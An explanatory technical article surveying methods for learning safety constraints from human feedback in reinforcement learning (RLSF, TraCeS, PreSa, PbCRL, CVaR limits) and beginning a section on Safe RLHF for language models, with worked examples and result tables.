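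Lin and Brown's solution is to combine behaviours instead of rewards. Each set of 16 comparisons comes from one person, whose goal is unknown. One network infers a short description of the goal from each set, and another learns behaviours that a person with that goal would like, which Lin and Brown call skills. For a new task, a controller chooses a skill at every step and learns only from the task's reward, which doesn't account for safety. If every skill avoids unsafe steps, switching between skills can't produce an unsafe step.

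Lin and Brown tested two variants on six simulated tasks, such as reaching a target without entering dangerous areas or moving in a given direction without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives average task reward relative to a method that knows the true safety penalty, and average violations relative to training on the task's reward alone.

| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
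| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and a model of all preferences, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills, first variant | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills, second variant | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| Task reward and a model of preferences about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| True safety penalty known | 1.00 | 0.01 |

On average, both variants removed nearly all violations and moderately reduced task reward. Their results also changed little when one goal accounted for ten times as many comparisons as each of the others. However, on the task with dangerous areas, the first variant had more violations than the simple sum of rewards (0.17 compared with 0.10).

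The row for safety-only preferences is the most relevant to DROPJ. Here the simulated people judged only safety, so the reason for every answer was known. Adding the learned reward then worked as well as knowing the true penalty, and better than the skills. Asking for a reason adds only about half a second per comparison, so the crowd method is useful mainly where the comparisons already exist and nobody can go back and ask for reasons.

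A program that applied the assumed penalty generated all the answers in these tests, so the tests can't show whether real people share a view of safety. The penalty was also smaller than the theorem requires. In one task, a clip had 64 steps worth up to 1 point each, so $K$ would have to exceed 128, but Lin and Brown used 10 because larger values made it harder for the simulated agents to learn. A simulated person could therefore prefer a clip with one unsafe step at the right speed to a safe clip at the wrong speed. The skills still avoided almost all violations, which suggests that the method doesn't need complete agreement on every pair. Random mistakes led to more violations but hardly changed the task reward, so someone who monitored only the task reward wouldn't notice the loss of safety.

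People may also agree that something is dangerous but tolerate different amounts of it. Lin and Brown point out that the crowd then shares only the most permissive limit. Switching between skills can break even that limit. If one skill involves a small risk during the first second of driving and another involves the same risk during the next, a controller that switches from one skill to the other after the first second takes both risks. Choosing one skill for the whole drive would prevent this, but the controller could then do less. Lindner and colleagues do something similar when they choose one driver to imitate before each trip.

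The method also does not distinguish safety from any other preference that everyone shares. If all the drivers in the database disliked hard braking, every skill would avoid it. The car might then brake too gently for a pedestrian, even though each of those drivers would have braked hard if asked.

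## Finding the unsafe moment in a clip

A safety label on a whole clip doesn't record when the danger occurred. Suppose a 20-second drive has 200 steps, and the car hits a cyclist in one of them. The rater marks the clip unsafe, and the learner has to infer which step was unsafe. If it copies the label to every step, 199 of the 200 labels are wrong, and the car may learn to avoid whatever else was in the clip, such as a bend or a parked van.

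### Safe only if every step is safe

One way to avoid copying is to treat a clip as safe only if every step in it is safe. If $p_t$ is the model's estimate of the chance that step $t$ is safe, and the model treats the steps as independent, then

$$P(\text{clip safe}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{200}.$$

Small errors compound in this formula. If the model assigns a 0.1% chance of danger to each step of a harmless 200-step clip, the clip has only an 82% chance of being called safe, because $0.999^{200} = 0.82$. Over 1,000 steps, that chance falls to 37%. To reach 99% for a 200-step clip, the chance of danger assigned to each step would have to be about 0.005%.

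In principle, the formula assigns blame sensibly. When a rater rejects a clip, training lowers each step's log-odds of being safe in proportion to $1 - p_t$, so most of the blame goes to steps that the model already rates as less likely to be safe. If one step has a 60% chance of being safe and the rest each have a 99.9% chance, that step gets 400 times as much blame as any other.

Reaching that point is difficult. An untrained network gives every step about a 50% chance of being safe, so it already predicts that a 200-step clip is almost certainly unsafe and learns practically nothing from the clips that raters reject. The safe clips push every $p_t$ towards 1. Once all these probabilities are close to 1, a single rejected clip can cause a huge correction. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, found that training on this formula with labels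 for whole runs either stalled or became unstable.

### Copying the label and letting safe clips correct it

Their method, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), goes back to copying. It gives every step the label of its clip and relies on the safe clips to correct the mistakes. For each kind of step, the best-fitting estimate is

$$p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}},$$

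where the two numbers count how often that kind of step appears in safe and in unsafe clips. If $p$ is below one half, the step gets a cost of 1, and otherwise 0. The policy then trains with an adjustable multiplier on the total cost.

Suppose 10 clips out of 1,000 contain a collision, and we estimate the probability that each kind of step comes from a safe clip. Driving on a clear road is equally common in safe and unsafe clips, so its estimate is 0.99 and it gets a cost of 0. The impact appears only in unsafe clips, so its estimate is 0. If the car passes very close to a cyclist in 15 steps of the unsafe clips and 10 steps of the safe ones, the estimate is 0.4, and every such pass gets a cost of 1, even when no collision follows.

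Chirra and colleagues prove that the best-fitting estimate may label a safe step unsafe but never an unsafe step safe, so a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it. The proof assumes that raters catch every violation and have seen every kind of step. A neural network only approximates the best fit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

Copying also fails when most clips are unsafe. If 60% of the clips contained a collision, driving on a clear road would have an estimate of 0.4 and count as unsafe.

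A car that wrongly treats a place as unsafe tends to keep doing so, because it avoids the place and never produces the clips that would show it is harmless. The opposite mistake gets corrected when the car goes there, which is fine in a simulator but might mean an accident on a road.

To save raters' time, RLSF shows them only runs with unfamiliar behaviour. A program gives similar situations the same code and records the codes from every run raters have seen. It shows them a new run only if the run contains enough unseen codes, so they review runs less often as the policy stabilises. In one comparison, choosing about 1,950 runs this way worked better than choosing 2,000 at random or by the model's uncertainty.

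### Where whole-run labels were enough

A program gave all the feedback in the RLSF experiments. In seven simulated robot tasks, it judged whole runs of 500 or 1,000 steps. A walking robot with a speed limit had an average return of 2,783 and broke the limit in 0.05% of steps. The best run of a standard learner that knew the true cost had a return of 2,947. The gap was proportionally wider on a task where a small car circles between two boundaries (9.4 compared with 14.3), apparently because the learned cost was too cautious. Raising the cost limit recovered some of the return, but nobody would know in advance how far to raise it.

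These tasks suit copying because the violation depends on a single quantity, either position or speed. A robot beyond the boundary looks much the same in every rejected run. Brief contact with a small obstacle is harder to identify. On one task with such obstacles, longer clips made the learned cost far too high and the robot performed much worse. The program therefore labelled every step separately for all four tasks of this kind.

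RLSF also used a separate label for each step in driving, because an untrained car drove so badly that almost every longer clip would have been unsafe. It committed about as few violations as a learner with the true cost, and far fewer than one trained on reward alone, when driving on a blocked road, changing lanes and overtaking against oncoming traffic. But because every step was labelled, the driving results don't test whether RLSF can find the unsafe moment in a clip.

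People could hardly supply that many labels. On the blocked road, RLSF used labels for 6,242 drives of 100 steps each. Labeling them at one second per step would take 173 hours. At the same rate, labeling for one of the obstacle tasks would take 91 days without a break. A rater could mark stretches of a drive instead of single steps, but would still have to watch thousands of drives closely.

A cost learned on one robot can be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost with a simple simulated robot called Point, leaving out information about the robot's own body, and then used that cost to train a four-legged robot. On the obstacle task, the four-legged robot stayed within the limit, but its return was somewhat lower than that of one trained on the true cost.

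### Blame as a drop in probability

Some behaviour is acceptable only up to a point. A car may cross a lane marking to avoid a pothole, but it shouldn't stay there. RLSF can allow some unsafe steps, but a programmer has to set how many. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) designed *TraCeS* to learn both the cost and the limit from raters' verdicts on whether a run is still acceptable. They assume that once a run becomes unacceptable, it stays unacceptable.

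A network processes the run in order and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At each step it outputs a factor $f_t$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors so far is the predicted chance that the run is still acceptable. The cost of a step is $-\log f_t$, so a step that sharply lowers this chance gets most of the total cost. The numbers below are invented.

| Moment | Chance that the run is still acceptable | Factor | Cost |
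|---|---|---|---|
| Over the lane marking for 1 second | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Over it for 2 seconds | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Over it for 3 seconds | 0.19 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Back in the lane | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0 |

Staying over the marking has a low cost at first and a high cost in the third second. RLSF would assign all three moments the same cost if they looked alike, because it scores each step without considering earlier ones.

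The researchers choose only the share $d$ of runs that must be acceptable, which was 0.9 in the main tests. The policy must then keep its expected total cost below $-\log d$, or 0.105. This limit is stricter than it appears. Each step's cost is capped at 7 to keep training stable. If every unacceptable run had one step at that cap and all other steps had no cost, only 1.5% of runs could be unacceptable, although $d$ allows 10%.

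TraCeS trains directly on the product of the factors, an approach that had caused trouble for RLSF. Labels given partway through a run make this easier. In the main experiments, a program gave a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in shorter tasks. If a run is acceptable at step 20 and unacceptable at step 40, it passed the limit between them, which narrows the search to those 20 steps. A person could provide the same information by pointing to one interval, since the verdict changes at most once.

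TraCeS averaged fewer than 25 violations per run on all 12 simulated robot tasks, each with a hidden limit of 25. It also did so when Low and colleagues allowed only 1,000 labelled runs per task, in addition to those used to prepare the network, though it often earned less reward. A simpler method that estimated a cost for each step and a separate limit averaged below 25 on five of the 12 tasks. RLSF, which knew the limit, stayed below it on average on seven of the eight tasks where the researchers could run it, but TraCeS earned more reward on six of those eight. However, an average such as the 24.7 violations TraCeS had on one task doesn't show how many runs exceeded 25, which is what $d$ is supposed to control.

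In another experiment, the program gave a single verdict on each complete run, and TraCeS received 5,000 runs for each of four tasks. It stayed within the limit on two tasks. On a third, a two-legged running robot averaged 50.8 violations, compared with 21.3 when it had learned from 1,000 runs with verdicts every 20 steps. TraCeS can therefore sometimes find the unsafe moment from one verdict, but marking that moment roughly helped more than collecting five times as many runs.

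Wrong labels mattered more on some tasks than others. With 5% of the labels reversed, a hopping robot's average number of violations rose from 18.0 to 33.9, while two other robots stayed below 25 even with 10% reversed. In a small additional test, a person judged whether the two-legged robot fell within 150 steps. After 100 labelled runs per attempt, TraCeS kept it upright in 20 of 30 test runs, RLSF in 15 and the simpler method in 10. The robot had no other goal, so the test didn't show whether it could stay safe while also doing something useful.

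### Learning from stored clips without a cost model

RLSF and TraCeS both collect new behaviour during training. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) proposes PreSa, which uses only stored clips. For each pair, the rater says which clip performs the task better and whether each clip is safe. In the pedestrian example, a rater could mark clip A unsafe and still prefer it for its smooth driving, a preference that would never enter the data with DROPJ.

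Dai and colleagues had used similar feedback to train a reward model and a cost model for language models' answers. Gong and colleagues argue that this is riskier for driving or robot control, where small errors in both models can add up over many steps and training a policy on the models adds errors of its own. PreSa therefore adjusts the policy directly, much as direct preference optimisation does. It gives each clip the score

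$$\psi = \beta \sum_t \log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is an earlier policy that imitates all the stored clips, and $a_t$ and $s_t$ are the action and situation at step $t$. The formula leaves out a discount on later steps. A clip counts as probably safe if its score is above the average $z$ of all clips:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\psi - z)}}.$$

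The policy learns from the performance preferences under the constraint that the correct safety labels have a high enough average probability. An adjustable multiplier enforces this constraint.

These formulas don't locate the unsafe moment. Training on a rejected clip makes every action in it less likely, with equal weight on each, and training on safe clips has to make the harmless ones likely again. In effect, PreSa also copies the clip's label to every step, but applies it to actions rather than costs.

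On 38 simulated tasks with 10,000 pairs labelled by a program, PreSa kept its average cost within the limit on 31, and a version of Dai and colleagues' method did so on about a dozen. On the nine driving tasks, that version's average cost was 1.25 times the limit with the learned models, but 0.80 times the limit when its learner received the true rewards and costs. The learned models therefore caused much of the problem, as Gong and colleagues had argued.

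But simply imitating runs selected as safe using the true costs also stayed within the limit on 31 tasks. PreSa earned more reward than imitation on the driving tasks, averaging 0.32 compared with 0.18 on a scale from the worst to the best return in the benchmark, but it earned less on the other two groups of tasks.

Gong and colleagues also tried leaving out the performance preferences for pairs in which the preferred clip was unsafe. On eight tasks, the average reward fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. They conclude that performance matters even in unsafe clips. Another explanation is that the filter removed most of the data, since up to 83% of the clips on one of these tasks were unsafe.

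People supplied the feedback for two simulated driving tasks, a junction and a U-turn. Raters judged 87% of PreSa's drives safe at the junction and 83% on the U-turn, which means about one in seven was unsafe. When the policy learned from preferences about overall quality, without separate safety labels, they judged 80% and 73% safe. There were apparently 30 test drives per method and task, so the methods differ by only two or three drives on each task, and the case for asking about safety separately is still weak.

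### When the danger builds up before the impact

Finding the impact isn't always enough, because the car may have needed to brake earlier. Suppose it had to start braking two seconds before reaching a pedestrian but didn't. At ten steps per second, the missed decision comes 20 steps before the impact. If clips are 64 steps long and start at random points, 31% of the clips that include the decision end before the impact. A rater who judges only what the clip shows would mark them safe. Shorter clips make the impact easier to find, but more of the clips that include the decision then end before the impact: 63% with 32-step clips and 100% with one-step clips.

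| Method | Question for the rater | Blame for the missed decision |
|---|---|---|
| RLSF | Does this clip contain an unsafe moment? | A cost of 1, if such moments occur mostly in unsafe clips |
| TraCeS | Is the run still acceptable at this point? | Little, if there is a verdict between the decision and the impact |
| PreSa | Which clip performs better, and is each one safe? | The same as for every other action, if the clip includes the impact |

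For RLSF and TraCeS, marking only the impact as unsafe can be enough. Both train the policy by reinforcement learning, which estimates the future penalty from each action and can link a collision to the earlier failure to brake. The policy may need to crash many times in simulation to learn this. A planner that predicts only 15 steps ahead, as DROPJ's does, wouldn't predict the impact in time to avoid it.

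PreSa has no such estimate of future cost. If a clip ends before a decision causes harm, PreSa learns to repeat that decision, so it should benefit from longer clips. On one simulated drone task, the cost fell from 0.99 to 0.32 as clips grew from 32 to 128 steps, but the average cost over all tasks in that group showed no steady trend.

If raters judged only complete runs, TraCeS might identify the decision that led to a collision, because its predicted chance that the run is acceptable could drop at the first clear warning. Having raters also judge unfinished runs prevents this, since a run that hasn't yet led to a collision still counts as acceptable.

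Raters could also mark when the car should have acted differently. Waymo's raters already pick the moment when a danger first becomes visible, and the contractors in DeepMind's cliff experiment lowered their curves before the agent fell. Low and colleagues suggest adding short notes on what went wrong. Marking one moment per unsafe clip would take little extra time and would identify the late braking even if the impact came two seconds later.

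## When a learned cost underestimates rare disasters

A rater who marks the exact moment of danger still doesn't record how much harm followed. A constraint on average cost depends on the amount of harm, because one disaster can add more to the average than a hundred minor accidents. Li and colleagues, whose cost model appeared in the first section, argue that the usual way of fitting such models makes dangerous policies look safer than they are. They call their alternative preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL).

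### The same ranking with a different average

A model can learn the order of the costs from comparisons, but checking a constraint requires their average. In the invented example below, the true cost has a limit of 20, and the safety verdicts set the learned cost's limit at 0.

| Drive | True cost | True cost minus the limit | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −16 | −1.6 |
| 2 | 8 | −12 | −1.2 |
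| 3 | 12 | −8 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 5 | 100 | 80 | 1.0 |
| Average | 28 | 8 | −0.6 |

The learned costs rank all five drives correctly and classify each one correctly as safe or unsafe. But a policy that produced these drives would satisfy the learned constraint and violate the true one. On the scale of the first four drives, the fifth should have a cost of 8 points, and any learned cost between 0 and 4 leads to the same mistake.

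Li and colleagues expect the mistake to be common because safety costs tend to have a heavy tail, in which rare, very large values contribute much of the average. One failure often leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to remain in a dangerous position, so its total cost keeps growing. They find that the Bradley–Terry model tends to spread costs more symmetrically around the limit.

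A learned cost can underestimate rare disasters partly because of how the model learns from safety verdicts. An unsafe verdict raises the cost as strongly as a safe verdict lowers it, and both effects fade once the model predicts the verdict well. If training gives every safe drive a cost of −2 and every unsafe drive a cost of 2, the average stays below 0 as long as fewer than half the drives are unsafe, whether the unsafe ones end in a scrape or a death.

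In the main experiments, a program produced all the labels from the true costs, apparently without mistakes, so the comparisons contained only the order of the costs. Raters' mistakes might have revealed how far apart the costs were.

### A margin above the limit

PbCRL treats each safety verdict as one more comparison, with an imaginary borderline drive whose true cost is exactly at the limit and whose learned cost is 0. If $\hat C$ is the learned total cost of a drive, then

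$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\hat C}}.$$

A drive at the limit has a 50% chance of a safe verdict. In the standard loss, an unsafe verdict contributes $\log(1+e^{-\hat C})$. Li and colleagues add a margin $\delta$ to that term only:

$$\text{loss}_{\text{safe}} = \log\big(1+e^{\hat C}\big), \qquad \text{loss}_{\text{unsafe}} = \log\big(1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}\big).$$

An unsafe drive's learned cost now has to exceed the limit by $\delta$ for the model to predict its verdict as well as it previously did at the limit. Li and colleagues call the range between 0 and $\delta$ the dead zone. With $\delta = 1$, the upward pull on an unsafe drive at the limit rises from 0.50 to 0.73. At a learned cost of 5, the pull nearly triples, from 0.0067 to 0.018, but is still very weak.

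They also reward the model for spreading its costs out, by adding the term

$$-\zeta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\hat C)}{H},$$

where $\zeta$ is a small weight, $\text{Var}(\hat C)$ is the variance of the learned costs in a batch of drives, and $H$ is the entropy of the preference labels, a measure of how unpredictable they are. If all drives have nearly the same learned cost, the policy gets little indication of which behaviour to change. More variance makes a stronger training signal possible but doesn't make it more accurate. Doubling every learned cost, for instance, quadruples the variance without changing whether the average is above or below 0.

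On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, this term mainly made training faster. Halfway through training, the average true cost was 18.4 with the term and 24.8 without it. By the end, the costs were almost equal, but the return was higher with the term (23.4 compared with 20.7). Making the term's weight ten times as large reduced the final return to 6.5.

Training has two stages. In the first, the cost model learns from stored drives with a fixed margin $\delta$. In the second, the policy trains with an adjustable multiplier on the learned cost, while the cost model receives new labels from 2,000 more queries. During this stage, PbCRL also adjusts $\delta$ to bring the share of new drives that the model puts above the limit closer to the share that raters call unsafe. If raters call 20% of the drives unsafe and the model puts only 10% above the limit, the model is underestimating the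 danger and needs a larger margin.

### Robots among obstacles and cars on a highway

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with a standard Bradley–Terry cost model (adapted from the one Dai and colleagues built for language models), with RLSF, which gives each step a cost of 0 or 1, and with a learner that knew the true cost. They ran each method with five random seeds. In three of the tasks, a simulated robot has to reach a goal, push a box to a target or press the right button, and each collision with an obstacle adds 1 to the cost.

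They also tested two highway tasks, driving on a blocked road and changing lanes. For these tasks, the other three methods' results in the table come from online copies, Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on Autonomous driving simulator Block* and *Autonomous Driving on Autonomous driving simulator Lane*, whose PbCRL figures match those in the original paper.

| Task and limit | Measure | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard model | RLSF |
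|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Cost | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| | Return | 23.50 | 23.41 | 24.26 | 5.78 |
| Push, 35 | Cost | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| | Return | 4.77 | 3.20 | 4.09 | 1.07 |
| Button, 40 | Cost | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |
| | Return | 8.96 | 8.73 | 9.01 | −2.01 |
| Blocked road, 0.1 | Cost | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| | Return | 39.1 | 36.4 | 38.5 | 31.8 |
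| Lane change, 0.1 | Cost | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | Return | 51.6 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 44.9 |

The standard model exceeded the true cost limit on all five tasks. On Goal, its learned cost averaged 0.12, close to the learned limit of 0, while the true cost was 35% over the true limit. On Button, the learned cost was −0.51, so the policy appeared safe even though it collided about 51 times per run. These results are the best evidence for the diagnosis because they show a policy violating the real constraint while satisfying the learned one.

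Measuring label accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because on Button the standard model predicted 82% of labels correctly and PbCRL's model predicted 80%.

PbCRL kept the average cost below every limit, sometimes narrowly. On Push, where the limit was 35, the cost averaged 34.86 with a standard deviation of 3.13 across five runs, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. PbCRL also earned a third less reward on Push than the learner with the true cost. When Li and colleagues lowered Button's limit to 20, PbCRL's cost was 19.10 and the standard model's was 25.72.

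RLSF was safe but performed poorly. It lost three quarters of the possible return on Goal because it estimated a cost of about 90 per run, when the true cost was about 8. The comparison somewhat disadvantages RLSF, since it had to learn from labels for whole runs, even on tasks with obstacles. Chirra and colleagues used a label for every step on such tasks in their own tests, and they report that in seven of 11 environments RLSF came within about 80% of the best run of a learner with the true cost.

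PbCRL's advantage over the standard model was much smaller on three tasks in which a simulated robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. With a cost limit of 5, the standard model had average costs of 5.58, 4.91 and 5.89, while PbCRL's were between 4.62 and 4.85. On the second task, Walker2d, the standard model stayed within the cost limit and received more reward than PbCRL (2,807 compared with 2,659), so a plain Bradley–Terry cost doesn't always fail.

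None of these tasks contains a truly rare disaster. A robot that averages 18 collisions per run gives the cost model plenty of examples. The highway tasks come closer, but if a collision adds 1 to the cost and ends the drive, PbCRL's cost of 0.07 on the blocked road would still mean a collision in about one drive in 14.

### What the margin adds to the tail

To isolate the effect of the margin, Li and colleagues trained PbCRL with four margin values. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance to measure how far the learned cost distribution was from the true one. For two equally large sets of costs, this distance is the square root of the average squared difference between costs of the same rank.

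| Margin $\delta$ | Goal: distance from true costs | Goal: cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Push: distance from true costs | Push: cost (limit 35) | Push: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 36.1 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 35.8 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 16.8 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 20.3 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 29.1 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 23.6 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

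Without the margin, the results are close to those of the standard model, so the reward for spread alone can't explain the improvement in safety. A margin of 2 gives a less accurate learned distribution than a margin of 1, but a safer policy. The true cost falls every time the margin grows, which suggests that the margin works at least partly by making the policy more cautious in general.

The margin also seems hard to choose without knowing the true costs. On Goal, the model's accuracy on labels was 85% with a margin of 0.1, 87% with 1 and 88% with 2, yet the policy trained with 0.1 was far over the limit and the one trained with 2 was well under it. Adjusting the margin during training should help, but if these runs also used the adjustment, as the identical results for $\delta = 1$ suggest, it wasn't enough to keep the policy under the limit when the margin started at 0.1.

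Li and colleagues present a proof that the margin produces a heavier tail. They compare two models that start with the same learned cost for an unsafe drive and update that cost directly with the same step size. After any number of updates, the model with the margin gives the drive a higher cost. This holds for every unsafe drive, so more drives end up above any given positive cost.

The proof compares the margin only with the standard loss, so it doesn't show that the model recovers the true tail. The same update rule implies that the margin adds less than $\delta$ to a drive's cost. Subtracting $\delta$ from the cost learned with the margin gives a cost that follows the standard updates but starts $\delta$ lower, so it always stays below the cost learned without the margin. In the table of five drives, a margin of 1 could raise the last drive's cost from 1.0 to at most 2.0. That drive needs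 a cost above 4 to bring the average above 0 and show the violation, so the average would still be below 0.

As training continues, the increase approaches $\delta$ for every unsafe drive, so the margin acts more like a fixed penalty than a measure of how bad the outcome was. If safe drives score −2 and unsafe ones score 2, a margin of 1 raises the unsafe scores to almost 3 and lowers the permitted share of unsafe drives from 50% to about 40%. A margin of 2 lowers it to about a third.

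This argument, like the original proof, treats each drive's cost as a separate number and ignores the comparisons and the reward for spread. A neural network adjusts the costs of many drives at once and may stretch the tail further. It apparently did on Goal, since the learned costs had a long tail like the true ones and their average exceeded the limit when the true average did. The experiments therefore support the method better than the proof does.

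On the blocked road, though, PbCRL and the standard model were almost equally far from the true costs (5.9 and 6.0), yet only PbCRL kept to the limit. Something other than the overall shape of the distribution must explain that difference.

The later adjustment of the margin doesn't detect a missing tail either, because it counts violations without measuring how severe they are. In the table of five drives, one drive in five is over the limit under both the true and the learned costs, so the margin doesn't change.

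With stored drives alone, PbCRL's cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both above their limits. The second stage of training lowered these to 18.50 and 34.86, but it added new labels and adjusted the margin at the same time, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The stored drives also came from a learner that knew the true cost, which wouldn't be available in an application where the cost has to be learned. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, training converges to a locally best policy, but the proof concerns the learned constraint and doesn't guarantee that the policy meets the true one.

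### Mistaken and disputed verdicts

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes feedback without errors or inconsistencies. They tested how sensitive the method is to errors by adding some to the preference labels and remeasuring the distance between the learned and true costs.

| Wrong labels | Goal: PbCRL | Goal: standard model | Blocked road: PbCRL | Blocked road: standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
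| 0% | 16.8 | 42.7 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 24.5 | 53.4 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 36.8 | 60.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 82.8 | 79.6 | 9.4 | 10.2 |

On Goal, PbCRL kept its advantage with up to 10% label errors and lost it at 30%. But 10% errors already more than doubled its distance, to about what it was with clean labels and no margin. The test also doesn't show how many collisions the resulting policies would have had, which matters more than the distance.

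The margin also changes how the model handles disagreement among raters. In the standard model, the best-fitting cost for a kind of drive is above the limit if more than half of the raters call that kind of drive unsafe. With a margin of 1, about 41% is enough. Giving a large minority this much influence seems reasonable when someone could get hurt, but if many raters are careless, the policy will become too cautious.

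### Limiting the average of the worst drives

Even with perfectly learned costs, PbCRL would limit only the average cost. The next example uses invented policies and numbers. The cautious policy always has a moderate cost, while the fast one usually has a low cost but occasionally causes a disaster.

| | Cautious policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 95 drives | 19 each | 10 each |
| Cost of 4 drives | 19 each | 50 each |
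| Cost of 1 drive | 19 | 600 |
| Average of all 100 | 19 | 17.5 |
| Average of the worst 5 | 19 | 160 |

Under a limit of 20 on the average, both policies are acceptable, and the fast one looks safer because the 95 easy drives offset the disaster. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this kind of problem in language models "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

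The last row is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, at a level of 5%. It is the average cost of the worst 5% of drives. A limit of 30 on this number would rule out the fast policy and allow the cautious one. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2000), R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev gave a formula that makes it practical to optimise:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_z\left[z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\right],$$

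where $C$ is the cost of a drive and $\alpha$ is the share of worst cases. For the fast policy, $z = 50$ gives the minimum. Only the disaster exceeds 50, by 550 points, and it happens in 1% of drives, so the result is $50 + 20 \times 5.5 = 160$. A learning algorithm can adjust $z$ together with the policy. The best action may then depend on how much cost the car has already accumulated, because only the part above $z$ counts.

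Limiting CVaR is not really different from limiting the average cost if every collision costs 1, nothing else has a cost and each drive has at most one collision. For collision rates below 5%, the average of the worst 5% is 20 times the collision rate. A CVaR limit of 0.02 therefore permits one collision in a thousand drives, as does a limit of 0.001 on the average cost. CVaR becomes useful when some unsafe events are much worse than others.

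CVaR depends even more than the average on the numbers that comparisons don't provide. Suppose the learned model gives the disaster a cost of 60 instead of 600. The fast policy's average falls from 17.5 to 12.1, and its CVaR falls from 160 to 52. The error in CVaR is 20 times as large as the error in the average, and the policy would now wrongly pass a CVaR limit of 100. Replacing the average with CVaR therefore doesn't correct a cost model that underestimates rare disasters.

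One could instead limit the share of drives that raters call unsafe, much as TraCeS requires a certain share of runs to be acceptable. This limit needs only safety verdicts, so underestimating a disaster's cost can't distort it. But a drive with a cost of 21 would count the same as one with a cost of 600.

Rare costs are also hard to average, even when they are known exactly. Suppose an ordinary drive costs 12 and one drive in a thousand costs 10,000, for a true average of about 22. A batch of 100 drives has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. Such a batch averages 12, so with a limit of 20 the multiplier on the cost goes down, even though the true average is above the limit. Most of the other batches contain one disaster and average about 112. A CVaR constraint needs even more drives for a reliable estimate because it uses only the worst ones.

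Researchers have begun to combine risk aversion with learning from preferences. In *RA-PbRL*, Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) note that most existing methods optimise average reward, and they develop a risk-aware alternative. *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback* (2023) studies a version of CVaR that measures the worst cases at every step, rather than once for the whole drive.

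The two versions can give very different results. Suppose a drive contains two decisions, each with an independent 5% chance of costing 10 points. The worst 5% of whole drives cost 10.5 points on average, since two failures in the same drive are rare. The iterated version assumes the worst 5% at each decision, which gives 20. With a hundred such decisions it gives 1,000, the cost if every decision goes wrong. Planning for this protects against danger at every moment, but it might make a car so cautious that it hardly moves.

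Both papers aim for algorithms that provably learn efficiently, but even an efficient algorithm needs examples of the worst outcomes.

Risk aversion also makes false alarms more harmful. If someone wrongly assigns a cost of 600 to one of the cautious policy's hundred drives, the policy's average cost rises from 19 to 24.8, but its CVaR rises from 19 to 135, almost as high as the fast policy's. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) addresses risk aversion combined with unreliable answers.

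## Harmful answers in language models

One dangerous passage can make a long and otherwise helpful answer unacceptable. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to bring down a child's fever. The answer is clear and thorough, but one line gives ten times the safe dose of a medicine. Hardly anyone would prefer this answer to a clumsy one with the right dose.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To apply the methods of the earlier sections, researchers treat the model as the policy and the whole answer as the clip. The usual baseline is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University in 2023. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that is now small and outdated.

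### Two questions about each pair of answers

In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer is a refusal that mentions the legal risks, and the other is a complete, well-organised response to the request. The second answer is more helpful but also more harmful. A rater who must pick one winner has to decide how much weight to give helpfulness and harmlessness, and the label doesn't record that decision.

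Dai and colleagues therefore had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including violence, privacy violations and misinformation about safety. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The raters then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for each quality.

Raters agreed on 69.0% of the helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of the harmlessness comparisons. When they gave only an overall preference, agreement was 61.7%. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. Their approval rate was at least 90% when raters answered separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness, and below 80% when raters gave only an overall preference.

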